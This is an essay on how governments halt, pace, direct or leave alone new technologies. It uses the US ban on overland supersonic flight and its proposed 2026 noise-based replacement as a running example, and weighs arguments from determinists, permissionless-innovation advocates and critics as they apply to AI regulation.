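# Regulation and the Direction of Technology: Between Halting Development and Leaving It Alone

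## What it means to direct a technology rather than restrain it

Technology policy is how governments influence what people invent and build, and how quickly they do it. Governments have done more than stop worrying technologies or leave their makers alone, though public argument often considers only those two options. They have set limits that no product on the market could meet, funded research into one design and not its rival, and banned a single ingredient while allowing the product that contained it to stay on sale. People who study innovation disagree about how well these approaches work, and that disagreement now extends to advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

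Civil supersonic flight over the United States can illustrate most of the vocabulary used here. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, banned it in 1973 and in 2026 proposed to allow it again under new conditions.

### Rate and direction

An airliner can get faster, quieter or cheaper to run, but improving one of these usually means giving up some of another. The economist Giovanni Dosi gave this observation its standard form in a 1982 article, "Technological paradigms and technological trajectories". Dosi argued that engineers in a field share a paradigm, which is a common idea of which problems matter, which principles to apply and what counts as a better product. Ordinary progress then follows a technological trajectory, one of the paths along which people could have improved the technology. In Dosi's account, engineering only partly determines this path,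 and markets and public institutions also help select it, mostly early on.

A jet delivered in 2026 cruises at about the same speed as one from the 1960s, but it burns much less fuel per passenger and makes much less noise. Measuring progress by speed alone would miss these improvements. Technology has a direction (which version of it advances) as well as a rate (how fast it advances). Doubling every aeronautics grant would raise the rate and leave the direction roughly unchanged, whereas a noise limit changes the direction and may also raise or lower the rate. Rate and direction are not fully independent, because engineers are scarce, and a team that moves to quiet aircraft is no longer working on fast ones.

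Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling argue that power over social choices shapes the future, and that the appearance of a technology unfolding by its own logic suits those now making the choices (University of Sussex, *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece*, 2026). A reader could accept this argument about who decides and still doubt that a regulator would choose better than an aircraft company.

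### Four policies

A government can halt a new technology, pace it, direct it or leave it alone. The simplest way to tell these policies apart is by what each lets developers do once it takes effect.

Restraint here means a decision to ban, abandon or indefinitely withhold a technology or one of its uses, so the developer must stop. Pacing limits how fast a technology advances without fixing an end point, so the developer may do the same thing, but later or in smaller steps. For example, a regulator could pace supersonic travel by opening a few routes a year and studying the complaints before opening more. Directing changes which version of a technology people develop, so the developer may proceed today, but with a different aircraft. If the government leaves the technology alone, the developer builds whatever customers will buy, subject to the ordinary law of contract and damage that applies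 to every business.

A single rule can both restrain and direct technology. In the 1970s US agencies banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, from aerosol cans. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) recount in *Innovation and Technology Policy* that two innovations followed, propellants without fluorocarbons and new pump systems, and that both cost less than what they replaced. The ban restrained one variant of the technology, the CFC propellant, while directing the development of the wider field, spray cans, so it can accurately be described as either a prohibition or a nudge.

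A ban can stop one version of a technology and encourage another only if a workable alternative remains legal. If no other propellant had worked, the ban on CFC propellants would have ended the aerosol can. How a regulator defines the forbidden version therefore matters a great deal, because the definition determines which alternatives remain legal. The 1973 rule on supersonic flight, for example, defined what was forbidden by speed.

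### A ban on a speed

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves. On the way down, these merge into two pressure jumps, one at the nose and one at the tail, and people below hear a crack like thunder. The FAA ran flight tests on the effects of these booms in the 1960s and 1970s. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the proposal for the new rule, backlash from people who heard them led to the ban.

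The FAA banned civil flight above Mach 1 (the speed of sound), except under special authorisation, because it did not know how much sonic boom the public would tolerate and so could not set a noise limit. *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*, a set of FAA slides (Scata, 2025), quotes the original reason for the ban as "inconclusive results of research" on the effects of booms at the surface. The FAA said at the time that it was not targeting speed itself, and that aircraft might one day fly supersonically with no boom reaching the ground.

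Suppose a manufacturer had spent ten years making its aircraft's sonic boom very quiet. Supersonic flight over land would still have been as illegal for that aircraft as for Concorde, the loud Anglo-French airliner that crossed the Atlantic from the 1970s until 2003. The company would have earned nothing back on its investment, at least on routes over the United States.

The ban removed the commercial reason to build a quieter supersonic aircraft for overland routes, but it was not the only obstacle to supersonic airliners. Concorde was expensive to run and sold badly, and nobody can say how many supersonic airliners would have flown without the ban. NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, continued to study quiet supersonic flight, and the special authorisations made experimental flights possible.

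The ban on overland supersonic flight also stayed in place while the FAA considered noise standards for future supersonic aircraft. The agency asked for information in 1986, proposed takeoff and landing limits in 1990, withdrew the proposal in 1994 for lack of research, and proposed new limits in 2020 before turning to international talks.

### A limit on noise

President Donald Trump's executive order *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*, signed on 6 June 2025, directed the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days. It also required an interim noise standard to replace the ban, so even a president who wanted to remove "obsolete standards" did not propose to leave supersonic noise unregulated. The deadline was in early December 2025. AIN's *FAA Proposes Noise Rule for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (2026) reported that the FAA's administrator signed a proposed rule on 30 June 2026.

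The proposal would replace the speed limit with a performance standard, a rule that sets a required result and leaves the method to the maker. In this case, the boom may raise air pressure at the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, roughly one part in nineteen thousand of normal air pressure. An operator would have to show the FAA that its flights stay under the limit, obtain a formal finding that they do, and obey any conditions attached. It could then fly without asking permission for each route. The operator could choose how to keep the boom from reaching the ground, and could propose its own way of measuring the pressure, subject to approval.

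The FAA expects the first operators to use a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air above, so a shock wave bends upward as it descends. If the aircraft is high enough and only modestly faster than sound, the wave turns back up before it reaches the ground, and people below hear a low rumble about as loud as street noise. The pilot needs good weather data and must stay below the maximum speed the atmosphere allows along the route. Boom Supersonic, a US manufacturer, demonstrated the technique on 10 February 2025 under a special authorisation available under the old rule.

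Unlike a ban on supersonic speed, a limit on noise at the ground allows the technology to develop and encourages quieter designs. The FAA chose 0.11 as the limit because, in NASA's test flights and a 1980 study of Concorde, that level indicated that Mach cutoff had worked and only faint residual noise remained. The agency concedes that it still lacks the data to say what level people would tolerate. Aerospace America notes that the limit is a pressure reading, not a decibel level or a measure of annoyance.

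The interim rule may disadvantage one kind of quiet aircraft. NASA's X-59 is shaped to keep shock waves from merging, so that people below should hear a thump instead of a crack. It first reached Mach 1.4 and 55,000 feet on 12 June 2026, according to NASA (2026). It will later fly over towns in those conditions to collect residents' reactions. Under the interim rule, a thump above 0.11 would remain illegal however little it bothered people. Lee and colleagues cite a relevant warning from the policy analyst Robert Leone that a performance standard can become a design standard (a rule that prescribes the device or method) when regulators take the required performance from a prototype. The interim limit formally permits any method, but in practice it favours a way of flying rather than a new shape of aircraft.

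A second rule is meant to fix this by setting acceptable noise levels for takeoff, landing and supersonic cruise, using test data and evidence of what communities accept. Most of the effect on aircraft design probably depends on this second rule, since the FAA does not expect anyone to apply for approval of a new aircraft type under the first rule alone. The agency aims to finish both rules by mid-2027, and the executive order sets 6 June 2027 as the date for final noise standards. Public comment on the first rule closed on 17 August 2026, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) still described the rule as pending on 25 August. Congress was also considering the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act that summer.

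### The instruments

A noise limit is one of several instruments, and the table lists the main ones, each with a real example and a version for supersonic flight. In the last column, only the first and sixth entries describe measures that exist or that the FAA has proposed. The rest are hypothetical, for comparison.

| Instrument | What it does | Example | For supersonic flight |
|---|---|---|---|
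| Performance standard | Sets a result, leaves the method open | US car rule limiting injury to a dummy in a 30 mph crash | At most 0.11 pounds per square foot at the ground |
| Design standard | Prescribes the device or method | A seat belt in every new car | Mach-cutoff software in every cockpit |
| Technology-forcing standard | Demands what existing technology cannot do, by a deadline | US law of 1970 requiring 90% less carbon monoxide from cars by 1975 | A boom limit that no aircraft now meets, binding from 2035 |
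| Ban on a variant | Outlaws one version, permits the others | CFCs in aerosol cans | No Concordes, other designs welcome |
| Tax | Puts a price on the harm | Sweden's carbon tax, in force since 1991 | A charge for every boom |
| Subsidy or procurement | Spends public money on the preferred version | US purchases of early microchips for missiles and spacecraft | NASA's X-59 |
| Liability | Makes someone pay for damage afterwards | Asbestos makers' payments to sick workers | Airlines pay for cracked windows |
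| Disclosure | Obliges firms to publish facts | US factories' yearly reports of toxic releases | A public boom map for every route |

The categories overlap because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a technology-forcing standard can require either a result or a device. Requiring a result lets each firm look for the cheapest way to comply, including ways that nobody had thought of. Requiring a device can be cheaper for consumers when makers know far more than buyers do and searching through alternatives would waste money, but a firm that has fitted the device gains nothing by improving on it.

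Technology-forcing rules also carry a risk that milder rules avoid, because the regulator has to judge what an industry could invent if pressed, usually relying mainly on the industry for information. Firms may spend heavily and still miss the target if the regulator guesses too high, or comply using existing technology if it guesses too low. US law allows regulators to take this risk. In *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld emission limits that the company called infeasible (Johnson, *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, 2016).

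Johnson cites Lee Vinsel, another historian of technology, who says that a performance standard has two parts, a criterion and a testing protocol, and that the protocol lets firms design as they like. The FAA had neither part in 1973. A tax on sonic booms would have had the same problem, because someone has to count and measure the booms before they can be taxed. Research funding doesn't require such measurement, which helps explain why governments often pay for a technology well before they can regulate it. Following the economist Mariana Mazzucato, Johnson groups the state's tactics into research funding, procurement and technology-forcing rules. Mazzucato's book concentrates on the funding, Johnson notes, but the other two mattered as much in the second half of the twentieth century.

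Which of the four policies an instrument serves depends on its stringency and on how many ways a maker has to comply, not on the type of instrument. A sonic boom tax of a million dollars a flight would halt the technology as surely as the 1973 rule did. A performance standard that allowed no boom would do the same, while one that allowed ten pounds per square foot would change nothing.

### When to act

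All of these instruments face a problem of timing that writers on technology call the Collingridge dilemma. The British scholar David Collingridge described it in 1980, in a passage Johnson quotes: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, Collingridge continued, changing the technology has become slow and costly.

People draw opposite lessons from the dilemma. Some conclude that regulators should act early, before factories are built and habits form around the harmful version of a technology. Others think most early rules will be wrong, aimed at harms that never arrive, and that regulators should wait until the technology has found its market. The dilemma supports neither conclusion, because acting early and acting late both have drawbacks, and how serious each is depends on the technology.

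Johnson thinks Collingridge overstated how hard it is to change a technology once it is widely used. By 1970 the car was about as established as a technology can be, with an enormous industry behind it, yet emission and safety rules then helped turn it into a machine run by computers. Johnson also notes that nobody at the time foresaw the computers, which supports the other half of Collingridge's dilemma, the difficulty of prediction, since the effects of a rule can be as hard to foresee as the effects of an invention. One industry in one country cannot show that every mature technology will change this way, but it does show that a technology in wide use can still be changed.

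Supersonic flight is an unusual case of the dilemma because the harm was clear from the start. Anyone under a test flight could hear the noise, and the FAA acted on good evidence of annoyance before any supersonic airliner had entered service. The rule, rather than the technology, then proved hard to change, and it remained in force more than twenty years after Concorde stopped flying.

### Why paths harden

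Late change is costly largely because of path dependence: past investment in one path tends to make further investment in it more attractive. Mechanics learn one engine, airports order equipment for it, and suppliers tool up, so the next engine sells better if it resembles the last. Users' habits also matter. Johnson describes engineers working on antilock brakes in the 1960s whose rule was that drivers must not have to learn anything new, which excluded some designs before anyone had tested them.

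Lock-in is path dependence strong enough that a rival path cannot catch up without outside help. The economist W. Brian Arthur published a well-known model of it in 1989. In a simplified version with invented numbers, two engines, A and B, come on the market together. Half of all buyers value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half the reverse. Each engine sold adds 0.1 to the value of its type for every later buyer, because spare parts and trained mechanics become easier to find. At first everyone buys the engine they prefer. But buyers arrive in random order, and eventually one type, say A, gets more than 20 sales ahead. From then on everyone buys A, even those who would otherwise prefer B, because A's lead in sales adds more than 2 to its relative value and they valued B only 2 higher to begin with.

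Neither engine was better. The order in which the first customers arrived determined which one won, and no later customer has a reason to choose the other. Delay also increases the subsidy needed to change the outcome. At a lead of 30 sales, a subsidy slightly above 1 per engine brings B's natural customers back, but at a lead of 100 it takes more than 8. Much of the case for acting early rests on this arithmetic, and economists have built related effects into formal models of where firms spend their research money.

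The model leaves out the possibility that the advantage of numbers eventually ends or that a third engine makes both obsolete. It also gives no reason to think a government would back the right engine. An official who subsidises B at the start on a hunch can lock it in just as thoroughly.

### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement about directing technology is over four factual questions, and a person's answers to them largely determine which of the four policies looks sensible.

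One question is whether policy changes what people invent, or only which existing products they sell. Because the new rule leaves manufacturers free to find affordable ways to keep booms off the ground, the FAA assumes they will, but it says it cannot estimate the cost. Mach cutoff itself came out of research and test flights done while the ban was in force. US car emission standards offer a much longer record of evidence.

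A government that tries to direct a field may stall it or send it the wrong way. The 1973 rule removed the noise but also the incentive to make aircraft quieter, and the 2026 limit may hold back the X-59's approach until a second rule arrives. People who would leave technology alone expect such errors to be normal and slow to correct, while those who would direct it see them as drafting faults that a better rule can fix.

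Whether a chosen direction lasts also depends on other countries. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for air transport, does not expect to finish its standard for low-boom flight until 2031. The FAA decided not to wait, acting under an order whose declared aim is American leadership. If each government loosens its rules for fear of falling behind the others, one that chose a direction alone may not be able to keep to it, though a government with a large market can sometimes set terms for everyone who wants to sell there.

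Engineers can develop quieter aircraft without building louder ones, but it is much less clear that AI can be given useful abilities without dangerous ones. The same general training might produce both. If it does, governments could not direct AI development toward a safer version, and would have to choose among halting it, pacing it and leaving it alone.

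## The case for leaving technology's course alone

Some people would leave a technology's course alone because they believe nobody can change it. Others believe governments can change it but will usually make it worse. The two camps often take the same side in policy debates, but their arguments contradict each other, because a regulator cannot worsen a course that nobody can change. A person could still consistently hold one view about some technologies and the other view about the rest.

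### The claim that the course is fixed

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic, and that societies adapt to it more than they steer it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) gave a blunt version in *The future of AI is already written*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They hold that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone now decides, because physics limits which technologies work and economic incentives determine which of those get developed. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers can only delay.

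Much of the evidence offered for leaving technology's course alone is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out how to smelt aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. In AI, Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

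They also point to societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farming, street grids around central plazas, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which every society facing it will eventually find.

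People do seem to have refused some technologies, such as nuclear power in the United States. Barnett and colleagues answer that a society can easily give up a technology when a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price, and nuclear power had coal and gas. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and several countries built them. Human cloning has no substitute either, but they argue that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage, so one generation's decision not to use it proves little. Because AI could raise output in almost every line of work, they expect any country that refuses it to fall far behind. They also expect AI that replaces workers to outcompete AI that assists them.

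### How often people invent the same thing

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers studies that try to measure how often inventors and researchers duplicate each other's work, counting the projects that nobody duplicated as well. Lists of famous coincidences cannot show this rate, because their compilers went looking for coincidences. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5% over a project's life. Structural biologists deposit almost every protein model they finish in a shared database, usually before publishing, and researchers who searched it found more than one team working on 2.9% of the proteins. The rate is far lower for US patents. Between 1998 and 2014, the patent office ruled on 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equivalent to about 0.02% of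 the successful applications from a similar period.

Clancy uses these rates for a rough test of inevitability. If the first person to have an ordinary idea drops it, and the chance that someone else publishes it is 2 or 3% a year, the chance that nobody publishes it for 20 years is between 54 and 67% (0.97^20 to 0.98^20).

Important ideas are more likely to be rediscovered because more researchers work on them. The most popular group of proteins in the database attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is 10%, the chance that an idea stays lost for 20 years drops to 12%. Clancy concludes that the core of human know-how is fairly secure but its more minor parts are not. This is compatible with the legal scholar Mark Lemley's argument in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that nearly all major inventions had several independent inventors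 at about the same time.

When communities of scientists lose touch, their work diverges. During the First World War, citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics grew less alike every year until the war ended. Soviet and American mathematicians also developed different specialities during the Cold War. Clancy says it is unclear how much either side's mathematics suffered from missing the other's results, and a determinist could fairly count this as support.

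The timing of inventions is also a problem for Barnett and colleagues, who say that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist. The magazine Asterisk describes a project to chart more than 1,550 technologies and the links between them. The chart supports the idea that inventions depend on earlier ones, but some came long after their prerequisites. Glassblowing is about 2,000 years old and the water clock, which works on a similar principle to the hourglass, is at least 3,500, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. The Soviet scientist Oleg Losev made a working light-emitting diode in 1927, and American companies had to reinvent it in 1962. Both cases fit the claim that a useful device is eventually invented, but even a 35-year delay is a long time for policymakers.

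Most importantly, simultaneous invention shows that some version of a device was bound to be invented, not that every variant was. Once jet engines existed, somebody was going to build a fast airliner, but that does not mean it had to be loud on the ground. Barnett and colleagues themselves note that writing appeared on clay in one place and on papyrus, bamboo or bark in others. A government that wants a different propellant in spray cans is asking for a difference of about that size. A determinist could reply that the workable variants are usually few, and that inventors will find the best of them by many routes. Clancy takes this possibility seriously, and it may be true in some fields but not others.

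### Drago's reply

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago likens the Mechanize position to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who is saved before anyone is born. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI models meant to serve individual users, so both sides of this dispute have a commercial interest in it. His best historical example is the wheel. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but built no carts or wagons. The Maya built raised limestone roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, and still moved their goods without wheels. The usual explanation is that the region had no animal fit to pull a cart. Drago answers that a wheelbarrow doesn't need an animal, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded them instead of harnessing them.

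The absence of wheeled transport in Mesoamerica is a good counterexample to the claim that societies with the same problem and the same knowledge always reach the same solution. It is poor evidence that societies steer technology, because nothing suggests that anyone there compared carts with porters and chose porters. The llamas in the example also come from South America, where the roads were much steeper. Transport without wheels lasted only until people with wheels, steel and guns arrived.

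For the modern period Drago relies mainly on renewable energy. Fossil fuels were cheaper for a long time, but government subsidies and investors sustained wind and solar power until they could compete on cost. Drago puts renewables at close to half of electricity production without giving a source. The larger weakness is that renewables are a substitute for fossil fuels. Solar panels and coal plants both supply electricity for the same uses, so Barnett and colleagues can accept Drago's whole account without changing their argument. The Apollo moon landings, another of Drago's modern examples, have a similar problem. The United States went to the moon because it was competing with the Soviet Union, and determinists say that such competition drives technology. Drago also cites the AI industry itself, since OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return. That shows people can make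 a technology arrive sooner, which Barnett and colleagues do not deny.

Still, Drago could have made more of the energy example, which shows that policy can help make a substitute cheap. Barnett and colleagues treat a cheap substitute as something a society either has or lacks, but solar power was a bad substitute for coal until subsidies and mass production made it a good one. The cheaper substitutes for CFC propellants likewise came after the American ban. If only technologies with cheap substitutes can be constrained, a government that wants to constrain one should start by paying for the substitute.

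Drago also calls the Mechanize thesis unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology people gave up must not have offered a decisive advantage. The complaint is fair, because Barnett and colleagues offer no way to measure that advantage before the outcome is known. Drago's taunt that people who believe in an inevitable future have no need to work for it is much weaker. Mechanize's founders say openly that they want automation sooner, and a person can reasonably try to speed up something that is coming anyway.

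The historical failures that Barnett and colleagues list are mostly failures to contain a technology. Catholic monarchs licensed printing presses, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and the United States restricted strong encryption in the 1990s. Only the American government also tried to change the technology, by promoting encryption that gave officials a way in, and that failed too. Even if every example is sound, the list is mainly evidence against restraining technology and includes only one example of a failure to direct it.

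Barnett and colleagues also concede that it may be possible to delay a powerful technology or regulate its use, but they rule out forgoing it for good. Their position leaves room for pacing technology and for a good deal of directing it, although their title suggests otherwise. They advise against delay because they separately judge that the gains from full automation will far exceed the costs. Someone who agreed with them about where technology will end up but disagreed about those costs could sensibly favor delay.

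### When competition decides

Allan Dafoe, who leads frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, wrote a doctoral thesis on technological determinism and discussed it on the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025. He recalled that between the 1960s and the 1980s, writers such as Langdon Winner and Jacques Ellul described technology as a force that carried people along. Later historians studied how particular machines came about and found people arguing, guessing and making mistakes. By the time MIT Technology Review published *Prophets of Inevitability*, a column that predates the interview, scholars in the field found talk of inevitability "laughable".

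Dafoe thinks both groups described what they saw. The more closely a scholar looks at events, the more choice there seems to be, but trends over centuries seem hard to change. Dafoe attributes this to military and economic competition. A group can ignore a new technology until another group uses it to gain an advantage. Then the first group has to adopt it or lose resources to its rival. Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* supports part of this explanation. They argue that countries adopt new technology faster when competition among states is stronger, because leaders fear attack or coercion. They study the adoption of technology that mostly came from abroad, so their work does not show whether competition also determines what people invent.

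Japan is Dafoe's main case. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years, the government brought gunsmiths together in one place and paid them not to make guns. Historians dispute how far guns disappeared, but Japan's weapons fell well behind the West's. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon and demanded trade. Within a few decades Japan had remade itself as an industrial power. Dafoe takes this as proof that Japan could choose to hold back a technology, but only as long as stronger countries left it alone. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that the sea had made invasion difficult and given Japan time that a country on the Asian steppe would not have had.

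This account is more useful than the image of the valley because it gives the conditions under which determinism should hold. Technology should behave as determinists expect when one version gives its users a large advantage over rivals who lack it, and when they could soon use that advantage against those rivals. Where the advantage is small or the rivals are far off, a society has more freedom, possibly for centuries. Competition also selects for only some features. Airlines compete on fuel and fares, and the people who hear a sonic boom from the ground are mostly not their customers. A rule can change a feature like noise without putting anyone at a serious disadvantage, provided that the change costs little or that rivals accept the same rule.

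Dafoe is nonetheless wary of steering. Steering requires finding two paths that would both work with some effort, then foreseeing which would have better consequences several inventions later. Entrepreneurs would pay well to know which paths would work, so that knowledge rarely goes unused. Dafoe also thinks people exaggerate path dependence, and that most technologies won because they were better. These doubts are partly about whether the course can change at all and partly about whether anyone knows enough to change it well. Many people who reject determinism share the second doubt.

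### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, is the best-known defender of a default rule called permissionless innovation. In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), Thierer argued that people should be free to experiment with new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, and that society can deal with other problems as they appear. The usual alternative is the precautionary principle, which Thierer called the "mother, may I" approach in an interview with the R Street Institute. It requires developers to show that an invention is safe before they may use it.

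Supporters of this default argue that people learn by trial and error, and that a ban prevents the trials. If the 1973 rule had let quiet supersonic aircraft fly, regulators might have learned decades ago how much noise people would tolerate. Thierer adds that rules should respond to evidence of concrete harm rather than imagined worst cases, and should usually come after the fact. Thierer's book *Permissionless Innovation* predicts that a precautionary default would bring fewer services, higher prices and slower growth. Thierer still expects some governance, much of it through industry codes, negotiated guidelines and other "soft law".

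What permissionless innovation allows depends heavily on its exception for serious harm. Thierer admits that harm has no agreed definition, so two people can both endorse permissionless innovation and disagree completely about whether the case against a given AI model is compelling. He also concedes that the precautionary principle comes in many versions and is often less rigid than its critics suggest. Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* reports a complaint by the researchers Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir that some policymakers now present any precaution about technology as Luddism.

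The more serious objection is that dealing with problems after they appear works only when people can still undo the damage and change the technology without too much difficulty. Lock-in makes change harder with every sale, and some harms cannot be undone at all. According to an article in the R Street Institute's news pages, Thierer's test for AI is whether it poses a concrete, near-term threat. Such a test would miss a distant catastrophe even when the evidence for it is good.

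### The knowledge problem

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy runs on never exists in one place. Each person holds a little of it, and much of it is local or hard to put into words. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the law professor Gregory Dickinson applies this argument to new technology. To write a good rule for self-driving cars, legislators would have to understand sensors and software, as well as how drivers in each town treat one another, how much risk each person accepts for convenience, and what the local weather does to the roads. Dickinson thinks better data and better AI would not give legislators everything they need to know, because some of this knowledge forms only when people have to choose. For example, he did not know how much fire insurance he wanted on a new house until he had to buy it.

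In *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) found that the EU's first draft of its AI Act, published in 2021 and over 100 pages long, did not contain the words "large language model", "transformer" or "generative". Three years later, such models were regulators' main worry. Bryan and Teodoridis also warn that capping the size of models could block research into controlling them, since they see growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to align with their users' intentions. They cite nuclear power as a precedent, saying that US regulators in the 1960s favoured one family of reactors before anyone knew enough to choose.

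Hayek's argument is strong against a government that picks the device, but weaker against a performance standard or a tax, which leaves that choice to the maker. Regulators still have to set the level of the standard or tax, which the FAA has found hard to do for sonic booms. But no market supplies that level either, because prices carry knowledge about things that people buy and sell, and nobody buys or sells quiet under a flight path.

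Bryan and Teodoridis accept that markets misdirect research too. Inventors keep only part of the benefit when others build on their work, and they often bear only part of the harm their products cause, so they may race to release something shoddy. Bryan and Teodoridis even say that unguided markets are less likely to give the right incentives in innovation than in most other areas. They therefore ask whether regulation or the market would do better on a given question, since both direct research using poor information.

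Mariana Mazzucato and Fausto Gernone took the argument further in a 2024 article for Project Syndicate. They grant that EU officials called the 2021 draft "future-proof" and then had to revise it hurriedly after ChatGPT appeared. But they think its limits on police use of biometric AI will last, because those limits apply to a use of the software, however it works. They mainly argue that innovation always has a direction, that this direction depends on the conditions in which people innovate, and that public policy already influences those conditions. Governments fund research, grant patents, buy early products and decide who pays for accidents. On this view, a government cannot leave technology's course alone, because its policies affect that course whether or not it means them to.

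Supporters of a free market can accept that government already influences technology by accident and still doubt that it would do so well on purpose. They could ask it to stop both subsidising and banning technologies. But the government's existing influence undermines any claim that the present course is what inventors and customers would have chosen by themselves. It also means that anyone defending the current mix of subsidies and legal protections is defending a policy and has to justify it.

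### General law instead of special rules

Dickinson would instead rely on law that applies to everyone, such as the rules on negligence, contract and fraud. Dickinson says people greet a new technology with wonder, then fear it, then pass laws that age badly, as they did with the printing press, magazines and the elevator. General law doesn't require a new statute for each invention. When a Georgia phone book printed a repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear", a court could treat the misprint as libel even though no one had meant to write it. Dickinson argues that the same reasoning applies to a chatbot that invents an accusation, if its maker designed it carelessly or left the falsehood up after learning of it.

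Self-driving cars are a harder case for this idea. If a car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, nobody may be able to tell whether the code, the training data or an interaction between systems was at fault. Dickinson admits that this makes any law based on fault hard to apply, and offers several solutions. Courts could leave the loss with the victim and let insurance cover it, make manufacturers pay without proof of fault, or presume carelessness and require the manufacturer to disprove it. In litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated by themselves, a federal court let the claims proceed even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify a specific software bug.

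These liability rules would have very different effects on what carmakers build. A carmaker that pays for every crash has more reason to develop a cautious car than one that pays only when the victim can find the bug that caused it. A judge who chooses between the rules is therefore directing the technology, based on the facts of a single accident. General law may still be the better method, even though it also influences technology's direction, because judges can correct it case by case.

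Lawsuits also work poorly for some harms. A small nuisance to millions of people gives none of them a reason to sue, and damage to the ozone layer has no single culprit. A company that causes a catastrophe may not have the money to pay for it. Bryan and Teodoridis report that economic theory mostly favours liability after the event over bans beforehand when the outcome is very uncertain, but they would keep advance restrictions for specific, foreseeable and preventable harms. They also cite work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman on harms that are irreversible and correlated across industries. For such harms, a planner may do better to keep AI out of the riskiest sectors until it has proved safe in less risky ones.

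### Who writes the rules

Even a well-informed government might not serve the public. Regulatory capture happens when an industry comes to control the body that regulates it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal outcome, because a firm may have a fortune at stake in a rule that costs each voter a few dollars. Dickinson thinks fast-moving technologies make capture worse. Officials need expertise, the leading firms have most of it, and those firms can present their own practices as the standard for everyone. Smaller rivals then have to adopt practices that suit the leading firms or leave the market.

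Dickinson's main example is California's 2018 privacy law. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, was funding a ballot measure for strong privacy rights, and legislators feared that voters would pass it. They rushed through their own statute, using some language from industry lobbyists that softened it. The law was vague, and large companies could afford to comply more easily than small ones.

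The episode is an example of capture, but it is a weak argument for having no rule. The industry's lobbyists got a weaker law than voters seemed to want, and firms with that much influence can also prevent a law from passing. Drago recalls how the fossil fuel industry paid experts to insist that renewable energy could never compete. Leaving technology to the market also leaves large firms in charge of its direction. Bryan and Teodoridis summarise Acemoglu's worry that a few rich companies will steer AI towards saving on labour, because they don't consider what wages are worth to society.

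Capture is therefore a better reason to distrust certain rules than to have none. Rules that prescribe a leading firm's existing method deserve suspicion, as do rules with high fixed compliance costs. Incumbents have less room to shape a rule that sets a required result, though they can still lobby over the level. The FAA's proposed sonic boom limit suits Boom Supersonic, which had already flown the technique that meets it. Stigler would have expected something like this, even though the agency based the limit on flight research.

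### What would count against each argument

The determinists' case would be weaker if a rule moved inventors to a different design and that design outlasted the rule or spread to countries that never had it. The old design would need to have given its users a real advantage, and someone would need to have estimated the size of that advantage beforehand. Otherwise, Drago's complaint about unfalsifiability would apply to this test too. The determinists' case would be stronger if firms immediately returned to the old design once the rule ended, or if rules changed what people bought but didn't affect research and patents.

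Different evidence bears on whether governments should choose. The knowledge problem would look less severe if regulators had often set targets that industry called impossible, and firms had met them at a tolerable cost by methods the regulators had not thought of. Stigler's argument would be weaker if large firms had fought rules and lost, and those rules had let newcomers take business from them. Dickinson's preference for general law would be harder to defend if courts had left harms alone for decades and statutes had then dealt with them quickly. A few successes of each kind would not be enough, because a government that guesses at random will sometimes guess right. The count should also include the failures and the cases where governments did not intervene and the market settled on the worse design.

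## The case for halting some technologies

The argument for halting a few technologies is that governments can't direct them, can't learn from mistakes with them, or both. A government can't direct a technology if nobody can build an acceptable version of it, and it can't learn from a mistake unless people survive with the means to try again. Someone who accepts this argument can still want governments to direct all other technologies or leave them alone.

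### When a change of direction is not enough

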